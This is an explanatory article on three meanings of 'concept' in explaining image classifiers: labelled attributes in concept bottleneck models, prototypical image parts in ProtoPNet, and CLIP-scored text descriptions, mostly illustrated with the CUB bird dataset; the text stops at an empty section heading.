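# Three meanings of "concept" in explanations of image classifiers: attribute labels, prototypical image parts and text descriptions

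## What the word "concept" refers to in explanations of image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as bird species or types of skin lesion. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which use millions of learned numerical weights to turn a picture's pixels into a score for each class. Reading these weights reveals almost nothing about why the network classified a photograph as one species rather than a similar one. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to provide those reasons. One branch, concept-based explanation, gives them in units larger than the pixel, such as the colour of a wing or the shape of a beak.

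Researchers who explain image classifiers use the word "concept" in three ways. Some mean a labelled attribute, which is a property with a human name, such as "black wings", that a model learns to mark as present or absent. Others mean a prototypical part, which is a stored piece of a training photograph that the model compares with pieces of new ones. In a more recent line of work, a concept is a piece of text describing what members of a class look like.

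### What a heat map leaves out

An older and still very common way to explain an image classification is a heat map, also called a saliency map or attribution map, which colours each pixel by its estimated contribution to the score of the predicted class. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the limits of these maps with an image of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The map highlights the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether their colour or shape mattered, or how much they mattered compared with the plumage. The maps for other birds also almost always highlighted the head or upper body, so they do little to distinguish one decision from another.

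Achtibat and colleagues then split the prediction among the network's internal channels and looked at which image patches mattered most to each channel. The largest contribution came from a dotted texture, which they located on the bird's torso. Someone with only the heat map would probably have guessed the red stripe. (The name "dots" is the researchers' own reading of the patches, as they acknowledge.)

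*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested whether people can fill in what a heat map leaves out, using networks that classified pictures with captions printed on them. The networks relied far more on the picture than on the caption. Online workers looked at 120 heat maps and judged which of the two had mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. This is a single set-up and a printed caption is an unusual feature, but the result is evidence against leaving the interpretation to the viewer.

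A concept can close the gap by giving a reason that a person can understand and check. In an example from *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a network classified an ox as a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the raw score for "dalmatian". *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same complaint about heat maps and addresses it by drawing a separate map for each concept.

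### Embeddings, CLIP and a set of bird photographs

A network does not go from pixels to a class in one step. It first converts the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) arranged so that similar pictures get similar lists. Networks can produce embeddings for image patches and for sentences too. The last step is commonly a linear layer, which multiplies each incoming number by a weight and adds up the results, with one set of weights per class:

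score of class k = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. If the c's are unnamed entries of an embedding, a person can't interpret the weights. If each c is instead a concept score, the number a model gives to one concept for one image, then each product of weight and score is that concept's contribution to the class score. Models that compute concept scores first and predict the class from those scores alone are called concept bottleneck models.

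Text enters through vision-language models, which place images and sentences in the same embedding space. The best known is CLIP, which the company OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and it learned from 400 million pairs of images and accompanying texts. In training, the two encoders process a batch of pairs, and the procedure compares every image in the batch with every text. It then adjusts the encoders so that true pairs become more similar and mismatched pairs less so. The measure of similarity between an image embedding u and a text embedding v is the cosine of the angle between them:

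cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of the image and text embeddings equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *CLIP*, OpenAI's plain-language account of the model, explains classification with dogs and cats: the model compares the image with "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and chooses the sentence that fits better. The text embeddings act as the weights of a linear layer, and nobody has to collect labelled photographs of dogs. The text doesn't have to be a class name. "A bird with a red shoulder patch" can be scored in the same way, which is what made text usable as a concept. OpenAI also reports two weaknesses that matter for birds. The scores can be sensitive to wording, and without further training CLIP struggles with very fine distinctions, such as those between flower species or car models.

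The birds come mostly from one dataset, known as CUB, which Wah, Branson and colleagues assembled from the photo-sharing site Flickr and described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (2011). It holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with around 60 of most. Paid online workers marked the position of 15 body parts in each photograph and answered questions covering 312 yes-or-no attributes. The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Their vocabulary came from an online tool for identifying birds.

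CUB happens to suit all three meanings of "concept" because it has attribute labels, many of its species differ only in some small part, and each species has a Wikipedia article to draw descriptions from. It is also hard to classify. Some pairs of species, including many sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even for expert bird watchers, and the 2011 baseline identified 10.3% of birds correctly from whole photographs. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) lists seventeen works that used CUB and no more than four for any other dataset with explicit concepts.

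Heavy reliance on CUB calls for some care. Wah and colleagues warn that its attribute labels contain more error and personal judgement than its species labels. Caltech, which hosts the data, adds that the photographs overlap with ImageNet, a large image collection commonly used to pretrain networks. A network may therefore have already been trained on some of the test photographs, so its accuracy on CUB may overstate how well it classifies new ones.

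### One bird, three explanations

The following schematic example uses a photograph of a male red-winged blackbird, which is black with a red and yellow patch on the shoulder. The numbers in the example are invented.

Given a photograph of a bird, a model built on labelled attributes returns a list of scores, such as black wings 0.96, red shoulder patch 0.91 and white belly 0.03. The scores show which properties from a fixed vocabulary the model has marked as present in the photograph. The list cannot include a property outside that vocabulary, even if it would help identify the bird.

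With prototypical parts, the explanation is a pair of pictures. The model draws a box around the new bird's shoulder and matches that area to a patch from a training photograph of another red-winged blackbird, with a similarity score of 0.88. The match shows which known example this part of the image resembles. It has no text label, so the viewer has to work out whether the likeness lies in the red, the border between red and black, or the angle of the wing.

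A model based on text descriptions computes a similarity of 0.31 between the photograph and the phrase "a glossy black bird with a red and yellow shoulder patch", and lower similarities for phrases written for other species. These scores measure how well the image fits what a person or language model has written about each species. The phrase describes red-winged blackbirds in general, so it stays the same even if the bird's shoulder isn't visible in the photograph.

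All three explanations concern the same red patch, and all three could accompany the same correct answer.

### Four kinds of concept

Poeta and colleagues reviewed papers from 2017 to July 2023 and found that definitions of "concept" differ widely. One definition they quote covers "any abstraction, such as a colour, an object, or even an idea". To deal with this variation, they sort concepts into four types.

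| Type in the survey | Definition in the survey | Plainer term | The survey's bird example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic concept | Human-defined attribute or abstraction | Labelled attribute | A beak |
| Unsupervised concept basis | Cluster of similar samples | Learned cluster | A cluster of green birds |
| Prototype | (Part of) a training sample | Prototypical part | The pattern of a hooked beak |
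| Textual concept | Part of a textual description of a main class | Descriptor, a phrase within a text description | "A bird with bright feathers" |

Symbolic concepts generally need images annotated by people, but researchers can either build them into a new model or look for them in one that has already been trained. Prototypes need no concept labels, but they have to be part of the network's weights, so they only work in models designed around them. Textual concepts use descriptions written by a language model instead of human annotations. In the papers under review, they too appeared only in purpose-built models.

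"Concept" can also refer to a learned cluster, which is usually extracted from a network that has already been trained. One early method, ACE, cuts the images of a class into segments, computes an embedding for each segment, and groups the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points around a chosen number of centres. Each group counts as a concept, and a further test estimates how strongly it affects the class score. A later method, ICE, replaces k-means with non-negative matrix factorization, which describes each embedding as a sum of a few recurring components and approximates the network's internal activity more closely. Both methods produce unnamed groups of similar patches, and *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) points out that somebody still has to label them by hand. Once someone labels a group "green plumage", other people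 will read it much as they read a labelled attribute. Without a label, they can only look at example patches, as they do with prototypes. Clustering is therefore more a way of finding concepts than a separate way of presenting them to people, and a comparison of the other three meanings covers most of the important differences.

Researchers disagree about whether attribute labels, prototypical parts and text descriptions should all be called concepts. Poeta and colleagues include prototypes because they are "higher-level terms than input features", which is a rather weak reason. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) treats prototypes and concepts as closely related but separate formats. A prototype is a representative sample, whereas a concept is what several samples have in common, such as the trunk, branch and leaf of trees. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical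 Image Analysis* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) goes further and places concept-based, prototype-based and textual explanations in three different families. Lee and colleagues by default use "concept" for something that natural language can describe. Attributes and text easily meet that definition, but an unnamed image patch meets it only after someone has described it in words. The term "concept-based" in a paper's title is therefore weak evidence of what its method will show a user.

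Psychologists have also disagreed about whether concepts are definitions or prototypes. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eleanor Rosch challenged the early view that a concept is a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. She proposed that people categorize by typical properties, so a penguin is a bird but not a typical one. The encyclopedia also reports that most researchers now accept that people use prototypes, remembered examples and theories. Rosch's prototype is a set of properties, so it is closer to a list of attributes than to the stored image patch that computer scientists call a prototype.

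### What an explanation does with a concept

Poeta and colleagues distinguish three types of explanation that can be built from a concept. A class-concept relation connects the concept to an output class, either by a weight (such as a large positive weight from "red shoulder patch" to "red-winged blackbird") or by a logical rule. A node-concept association identifies the unit inside the network that responds to red shoulder patches. Concept visualization marks the pixels that best represent the concept. For a labelled attribute, the result looks much like an ordinary heat map.

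A method may provide one or more of these. In the survey's classification, nearly all prototype models provide all three types, since each prototype is a unit in the network, has a weight for each class, and comes with a picture. The two text-based models in the survey provide only the class-concept relation, so users learn that a phrase counted towards a species but not where in the photograph the evidence was. Two models are a small sample, and *Show and Tell* (2025) describes a later model that produces a heat map for each phrase along with the phrase's contribution to the class.

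### What a concept means and how a model detects it

A list of types still runs together two things that can go wrong separately. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, pull them apart under the names of semantics and grounding. Semantics covers which concepts a model uses and what they mean. Grounding covers how the model connects those concepts to patterns in the data. In their notation, slightly rearranged, a model computes

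z = g(x), then c = h_S(z), then y = f(c)

where x is the image, z its embedding, c the concept scores and y the predicted class. S is the vocabulary, a list of concepts with their meanings. Choosing S is a matter of semantics. Building h_S, the function that turns an embedding into a score for each item on the list, is a matter of grounding.

Suppose that nearly every blackbird with a red shoulder patch in the training photographs also sits among marsh reeds. A model could then learn to raise its score for "red shoulder patch" whenever there are reeds. The semantics would be clear, since people know what a red shoulder patch is, but the grounding would be wrong. The user would see the same label and a high score whether the model had detected the patch or the reeds.

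The two steps can come in either order. In what Knab and colleagues call the top-down approach, the vocabulary is chosen first, and the model then learns to detect the concepts in it. Labelled attributes and text descriptions both work this way. For attributes, people usually choose the words, and the model learns to detect the attributes from annotated photographs. For text, a language model commonly writes the phrases, and a vision-language model such as CLIP scores each one by its similarity to the image. This saves a lot of labelling, but a phrase may be used without anyone having checked it against a real bird.

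The bottom-up approach finds patterns in the data and names them afterwards, as with learned clusters. Prototypical parts are closer to this approach. Knab and colleagues separate ProtoPNet, the best-known prototype model, from concept bottleneck models because it relies on learned examples and doesn't explicitly predict concepts, but their distinction between top-down and bottom-up approaches still applies reasonably well to prototypes. A prototype is tied to image evidence from the start because it is a patch of a real photograph, but it has no stated meaning, so the person comparing it with the matching patch in a new image has to supply one.

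## Concepts as labelled attributes

Labelled attributes are the easiest of the three kinds of concept to check. People choose the vocabulary, often from terms that practitioners already use, and annotators record which attributes are present. The model must predict the class from its scores for these attributes, such as "black wings". Anyone can count the errors in those scores by comparing them with the annotations, which isn't possible for unnamed image patches because they have no such annotations.

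Knab and colleagues add that, in practice, a person can tell whether a wrong prediction came from a misdetected attribute or from correctly detected attributes that were weighted badly in the final step. The person then knows whether to improve the attribute detection or the final step.

Researchers were already using attributes to recognise faces and animals in 2009, before modern neural networks. Networks that predicted classes directly from pixels soon became more accurate than these systems. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the approach by showing that a modern network could predict classes through named attributes with little loss of accuracy.

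### From image to attributes to class

Koh and colleagues write the prediction as

y = f(g(x))

where g turns the image x into k concept scores and f turns those scores into a prediction. (Their g covers two steps that Knab and colleagues keep apart, computing an embedding and scoring concepts from it.) To build such a model, they take an ordinary network, resize one of its layers to k units, one per concept, and add a training penalty whenever a unit disagrees with its annotation. The annotations are necessary only during training. At test time the model needs nothing but the image.

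For birds, g is Inception-v3, a standard image network, and f is a single linear layer, so a person can inspect the weight of each attribute for each species. For knee x-rays, f is a small three-layer network. A person can still read the concept scores, but no single weight shows how much each score affected the prediction.

### Three ways to train the two steps

Each training image comes with concept labels c and a class label y. L_C measures the error on one concept, and L_Y measures the error on the class. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training f and g.

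The independent bottleneck trains the two parts separately. The first sum runs over images i and concepts j, the second over images only:

- g minimises Σ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)
- f minimises Σ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f learns from the annotators' labels, although at test time it has to work with the scores that g predicts.

The sequential bottleneck trains g in the same way and then freezes it. The final step f learns from g's predictions, so it can adapt to their typical mistakes:

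- f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

The joint bottleneck trains both parts at once:

- f and g minimise Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)]

The number λ sets how much the concepts matter relative to the class. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier whose k units can represent anything. A very large λ gives the sequential bottleneck. For values in between, errors in the class prediction can change the concept scores.

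The choice between these schemes also decides whether f learns from hard or soft labels. The bird annotations are hard labels, plain 0s and 1s, and the independent bottleneck trains f on them directly. The sequential and joint versions instead pass f the logits, which are the unbounded numbers that g computes before anything converts them to probabilities. The conversion is

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

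A logit of 2 becomes a probability of 0.88, and a logit of 6 becomes 0.998. Both round to the same hard label, black wings, but in a linear layer the second logit contributes three times as much as the first. The final step can therefore use differences that have no obvious meaning for wing colour. This is one way leakage can occur, where class information passes through concept scores that are supposed to mean something else.

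Using logits as the input to f also improves accuracy. When Koh and colleagues used probabilities instead in the joint bird model, its error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that squashing the logits into the range from 0 to 1 makes training harder.

### Results on knees and birds

The x-ray task suits labelled attributes particularly well. The Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running study of people with or at risk of knee arthritis, supplied 36,369 data points, each showing one knee at one visit, from 4,172 patients. The model predicts a severity grade from 0 to 3. Its ten concepts describe features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and they are ordinal, with ordered levels instead of a yes or no. Radiologists use these features to assign the grade, so the concepts nearly define the class.

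The bird task uses the 200 species in CUB and 112 yes-or-no attributes. The table gives Koh and colleagues' test errors. The x-ray column shows the root mean square error in grade points, and the other two show the shares of species and attributes that the model got wrong.

| Model | X-ray grade error | Species error (CUB) | Attribute error (CUB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.034 |
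| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.034 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.093 |

On x-rays, the bottlenecks did slightly better than the standard network, and the sequential one matched it with only about a quarter of the training data. On birds, the standard network did better than the joint bottleneck by 2.4 percentage points and better than the other two by more than six.

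A standard network has no attribute scores, so Koh and colleagues measured its attribute error by fitting linear classifiers to its internal layer after training. Its 9.3% error is less impressive than it sounds because most attributes are absent from most birds, so a model that always predicted "absent" would also be right most of the time. The F1 score, which ignores correct predictions of "absent", shows a clearer difference, with 0.92 for the bottleneck and 0.77 for the standard network. If people know which attributes they care about, training the network on them works better than searching for them later.

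Using attributes also reduced the errors caused by misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of scene, then changed which scene went with which species for the test. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified between 48% and 50%. Black wings occur in many species, so they appeared against many backgrounds during training, and the network was less likely to associate the attribute with any one of them. The researchers call this a toy experiment and don't expect every set of concepts to have the same effect.

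### One row of labels per species

The bird labels behind these results describe species rather than individual photographs. Each photograph in the original data had only one annotator, who had no expertise in birds, and some annotators called a belly red where others chose rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow photograph received it. They then dropped attributes that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which reduced the original 312 attributes to 112.

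Later researchers have mostly kept this procedure. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) justifies it on the grounds that the raw labels are noisy, but warns that it may harm fairness in some cases. The procedure also erases real differences within a species. Female red-winged blackbirds are streaky brown, so if most of the photographs show males, the vote labels the females' wings as black.

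After the vote, the labels form a table with 200 rows, one per species, and 112 columns. Each image takes the labels in its species' row. In the independent bottleneck, the final step f is therefore trained on only 200 different inputs, each with a single correct answer. It learns to recognise rows of the table, and g handles the entire visual task.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured how far the table departs from the photographs. The species labels match the workers' answers for individual images on about 82% of image–attribute pairs, and on about 84% when the workers were most certain. Koh and colleagues' models match the species labels on about 97%, so they reproduce the table much better than people who looked at the photographs did.

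Part of the 18% disagreement comes from careless annotation, which a good model shouldn't copy. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can still get far above 82% only by marking attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the image. Hidden body parts can't explain all of the disagreement, because in nearly two thirds of the conflicts the worker marked an attribute as present and the species label marks it as absent. Whatever the causes, high attribute accuracy on CUB is weak evidence that a model detects attributes, because a model could score 100% by recognising the species and looking up the species' attribute labels.

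In the reverse test, Saralajew and colleagues gave three kinds of classifier the workers' answers for each photograph, without the image. The best one named the right species 37.5% of the time, while Koh and colleagues' joint bottleneck reaches 80%. The attributes themselves might support higher accuracy than 37.5%, since the workers' answers contain errors and an image can show degrees of redness that a yes or no cannot express. But the gap is too large to assume that the named attributes alone account for the bottleneck's accuracy.

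Switching to per-image labels makes the task more honest and the results worse. When Saralajew and colleagues retrained a joint bottleneck on them, its attribute accuracy fell from 94.8% to 80.2% and its species accuracy from 72.6% to 58.2%. (They used a smaller network than Koh and colleagues.)

The usual attribute labels on CUB are therefore similar to text descriptions, because both record facts about the class rather than what is in a particular picture. Anyone could turn a row of the table into a sentence, such as "a bird with black wings, a black crown and a cone-shaped beak", and that sentence would apply to every photograph of the species just as the row does.

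The attribute table still differs from text descriptions in some ways. The table covers the same 112 attributes for every species, including those the species lacks, while a description usually includes only what its writer thought worth mentioning. The table's entries come from people who looked at photographs of the birds, whereas a language model can write a description without looking at any. The network also learns its attribute detectors from labelled bird photographs, while a text-based model generally relies on what CLIP already associates with a phrase. If an experiment on CUB finds that attributes work better or worse than text, these differences probably explain the result, since neither the attribute labels nor the descriptions contain information about the particular image.

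The x-ray labels vary from image to image, so they differ more clearly from text. But radiologists assessed most of the ten features only in participants who had reached a certain severity in at least one knee, and the dataset has default zeros for everyone else.

### The cost of labels and post-hoc bottlenecks

Annotating CUB required about 3.7 million attribute values. Few datasets have comparable labels, and Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, list the need for concept labels as a main limitation of bottleneck models. Koh and colleagues argue that labels can be worth the effort where images are scarce, because a new x-ray may require another procedure on a patient, while a doctor already looking at one can note a few more features with fairly little extra work.

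A less demanding approach starts with an already trained network and uses concept activation vectors, which the 2017 paper *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* introduced. To find the vector for "stripes", a researcher collects images with and without stripes, computes their embeddings, and fits a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. In the 2017 method, researchers used the vector to examine a finished network by shifting the embedding of a zebra photograph slightly in the "stripes" direction and checking whether the zebra score rose.

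Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, put these vectors inside the prediction. They leave the original network unchanged and compute a score for each concept i by projecting the image's embedding z onto the concept's vector vᵢ:

cᵢ = (z · vᵢ) / ‖vᵢ‖²

A new linear layer then predicts the class from the scores alone. A penalty during training pushes many of its weights to zero, so each class depends on a manageable number of concepts. The scores are soft, since a projection can take any value.

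The team used 50 pairs of images per concept, with the concept present in only one image of each pair. On CUB, the original network correctly identified 61.2% of birds and the post-hoc bottleneck 58.8%. A bottleneck in the style of Koh and colleagues, built on the same frozen network, reached 62.9% with the full set of labels, but it needed about twenty times as many annotations as the post-hoc bottleneck to match the latter's accuracy. These accuracies are all well below Koh and colleagues' 80% because the underlying network is weaker.

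For CUB, the example images still came from the dataset's own annotations. Taking them from another dataset reduces the labelling work further. For a classifier of skin lesions, Yuksekgonul and colleagues learned eight medical concepts from a separate collection and nearly matched the original network, scoring 0.947 against 0.963 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On CIFAR-100, which covers a hundred kinds of animals and everyday objects, 170 general-purpose concepts were not enough, and accuracy dropped from 70.1% to 52.0%. If the underlying network is CLIP, no example images are needed, because the embedding of a word such as "stripes" can serve as the concept's vector.

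When the concepts are insufficient, a second linear layer that works directly on the embedding can make up for what they miss. Adding this layer raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 68.0%. However, part of each prediction then bypasses the concepts, so the concept weights no longer account for the whole decision.

A vector for "red" learned from borrowed images of cars and furniture may not respond properly to feathers. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, derive an upper bound on the error in the concept scores. The bound grows with the difference between the borrowed images and those of the task. To estimate this difference, they train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The more easily it does so, the less the borrowed concepts can be trusted. Class accuracy cannot replace this test, because even random, meaningless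 directions can give competitive accuracy.

### Concepts taken from the network's own features

With post-hoc bottlenecks, somebody still has to decide which concepts to look for, and the network may have learned different ones. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the concepts the network has learned. The method has four steps.

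1. They train a sparse autoencoder on the network's embeddings. This is a small network that re-expresses each embedding z through a layer of units h, only a few of which are active at a time, and then rebuilds the embedding as ẑ. Training minimises ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where the first term rewards accurate rebuilding and the second keeps most units at zero. Ideally, each unit comes to respond to one recognisable thing.
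2. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI that accepts images, names each unit. It receives ten images that activate the unit strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't. The instructions forbid class names.
3. GPT-4.1 then marks the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, which it views in grids of 25.
4. A new concept layer learns to predict these labels, and a sparse linear layer predicts the class.

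The autoencoder's units already produce scores, but a unit's name is only a guess about what the unit responds to. De Santis and colleagues therefore include the third step, which trains on labels for the name so that the score corresponds to the word the user will read. The result is a labelled attribute in the same sense as Koh and colleagues', except that a machine does the annotation.

Naming and annotating cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $45 for the 278 concepts on CUB, a small fraction of what 3.7 million human judgements would cost. The researchers limited complexity when comparing methods by requiring that five concepts, on average, account for at least 95% of a class score. Under that limit, their model identified 73.7% of the birds, compared with 76.7% for the original network. Two other bottleneck models, which used concepts written by a language model, reached 69.1%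 and 58.1%.

Using a model to label the concepts weakens the case for labelled attributes, because people no longer choose the vocabulary and the reference labels come from another model. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that good agreement with GPT-4.1's labels shows only that the concepts are consistent and learnable. On skin lesions, GPT-4.1 gave some concepts names related to skin tone, probably because it over-interpreted the highlighting around a mole. Schmalwasser and colleagues show why such mistakes matter more when they follow a pattern. Random labelling errors tend to cancel out over many images, but if a labelling model always marks "sky" and "clouds" together, the concept layer will learn to do the same.

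### Which attributes counted, and what raised their scores

When a bottleneck model's final layer is linear, each class score is the sum of the attributes' contributions and a constant, so these terms fully explain the model's last step. A user can see which named attributes raised the predicted species' score, which lowered it, and how the same attributes affected the score of a similar species.

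De Santis and colleagues' model misclassified one skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, and the breakdown traced the error to a high score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". When the researchers set that score to zero, the model gave the right diagnosis. A dermatologist would know from this which judgement to question, but not what in the picture produced the high score, because the score is itself the output of a deep network. De Santis and colleagues concede that this part of the model "remains a black-box" and that nobody has a systematic way to rule out that it relies on accidental correlations.

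The labels used in training affect which part of an image raises an attribute's score. Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes each attribute score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so they could trace every score to a place in the photograph. After training on species-level labels, the scores for head attributes peaked near the head 80% of the time, but those for body attributes peaked near the body only 18% of the time. The body attribute scores mostly responded to the head, because it is the best clue to the species and therefore to every attribute label assigned to it. With per-image labels, body attribute scores peaked near the body 46% of the time, but tail attribute scores still peaked near the tail only 8% of the time.

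## Concepts as prototypical image parts

A labelled attribute comes with a name but no place in the photograph. A prototypical part comes with a place but no name.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which most later work builds on. They argue that people often explain difficult identifications by comparison. Asked why a bird is a clay-colored sparrow, someone might say that its head and wing bars look like those of a typical one. Radiologists compare suspected tumours with prototypical images of tumours. Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2025), in *LucidPPN*, consider prototypes especially useful in fields that lack standard descriptions of what an image shows, such as radiology and histopathology (the study of tissue under the microscope).

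ProtoPNet learns its parts from photographs labelled only by species, so nobody has to mark beaks or record belly colour. The similarity scores in the explanation are the same numbers that the model adds up to reach its prediction. A heat map of an ordinary network is a reconstruction computed afterwards, and it may not accurately show what influenced the prediction.

### From patches to a class score

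ProtoPNet starts with the convolutional layers of a standard image network. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, they produce a 7×7 grid of embeddings, one for each of 49 patches. An embedding has 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. A prototype is a list of the same length, so the model can measure the distance d between a prototype and any patch. It then turns the distance into a similarity:

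similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The tiny constant ε keeps the score finite when d is zero. Distant patches score close to 0, and the score rises steeply as the distance shrinks. A squared distance of 1 gives about 0.7, one of 0.1 gives 2.4, and one of 0.01 gives 4.6.

For each prototype, the model keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, a step called max pooling, so one good match anywhere in the photograph is enough for a high score and a second match adds nothing. Each species has ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 for the 200 species in CUB. A linear layer then computes a weighted sum of the 2,000 scores for each species.

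This is broadly the same calculation as in a concept bottleneck model, and *Birds look like cars* (2025) uses the same notation for both. However, a prototype score gets its meaning from the training patch that the prototype corresponds to rather than from annotators' labels.

### Training the prototypes

A prototype starts as an arbitrary list of numbers. Chen and colleagues turn it into a recognisable bird part in three stages, which they can repeat.

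In the first stage, they train the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. The last layer stays fixed, with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between the prototype and every other species. Training minimises the classification error plus two further costs, λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep, where n is the number of training photographs:

- Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², over all patches z of photograph i and all prototypes p of its own species
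- Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², over all patches z of photograph i and all prototypes p of other species

The cluster cost, Clst, is low when every photograph has at least one patch close to a prototype of its species. The separation cost, Sep, is low when every patch in a photograph is far from the prototypes of other species.

The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the embedding of the nearest patch from the training photographs of its species, so the model can show that patch to the user. To place the box around the patch, the model enlarges the 7×7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and takes the smallest rectangle that contains the highest-scoring 5% of pixels.

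Moving the prototypes could change the predictions. A theorem in *This Looks Like That* guarantees that a correct prediction will stay correct if, among other conditions, the prototypes move only slightly and the correct species has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per species, the required lead is roughly 14 to 16 points, so the guarantee doesn't cover close decisions.

In the third stage, only the last layer changes. Chen and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the −0.5 weights towards zero, so that the model relies less on classifying a bird as one species because it doesn't resemble another.

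### A woodpecker's score, row by row

Chen and colleagues illustrate the result with a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The table shows three of the comparisons for the correct species and three for the red-cockaded woodpecker.

| Species | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
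| Red-cockaded | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |

The first row compares the bird's head with the head of a red-bellied woodpecker from the training photographs, and the second compares the wings. With all comparisons included, the red-bellied woodpecker gets 32.736 points and the red-cockaded woodpecker gets 16.886, so the model classifies the bird correctly.

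By the similarity formula, a score of 6.499 corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.0015, and a score of 2.452 to about 0.09, some sixty times as large. The head is therefore a very close match by the network's measure. But the three rows for the red-bellied woodpecker supply only about half of its points, so a person who looks just at those pairs of pictures misses the rest of the evidence. The red-cockaded woodpecker gets nearly 17 points, although none of its three listed matches is close, because moderate similarities also add up.

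### Accuracy against ordinary networks

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on top of six standard networks and compared each version with the same network without prototypes. The table gives the share of CUB test images that each network classified correctly.

| Underlying network | With prototypes | Without |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
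| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

Prototypes raised the accuracy of the two older VGG networks and lowered it by 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points for the others. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of comparisons behind each prediction.

These figures come from photographs cropped to the bird using boxes that CUB's annotators drew. The model needs no part annotations, but its best results depend on these boxes. On full photographs, the accuracy of the VGG-19 version dropped from 78.0% to 72.7%, and the two DenseNet versions dropped to 74.4% and 75.7%.

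### Why each species had its own prototypes

The separation cost and the −0.5 weight lead training to favour prototypes that are typical of one species and absent from the rest. Suppose a prototype of the Prothonotary Warbler came to represent plain yellow feathers. Photographs of Wilson's Warblers, which are also yellow, would match it closely. The separation cost would rise, and the −0.5 weight would lower the score for Wilson's Warbler, the correct species.

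Giving each species its own prototypes is sensible for telling species apart, but it keeps general properties such as "yellow belly" out of the vocabulary. *ProtoPShare* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Henslow's and Lincoln's sparrows, which each have their own prototype for the eye. Training can push such near-duplicates far apart in the embedding space, even if a person would see the same thing in both. The vocabulary also grows by ten prototypes with every new species.

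In ProtoPNet, Chen and colleagues discard a prototype when its nearest training patches come from a mixture of species, reasoning that such prototypes usually show background. Rymarczyk and colleagues examined the discarded prototypes and found that around 30% showed significant parts of the object. The method therefore removed some of the prototypes that came closest to being general attributes. It would presumably keep a prototype that shows a background typical of a single species, such as open water behind a seabird.

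### Merging prototypes and drawing them from a pool

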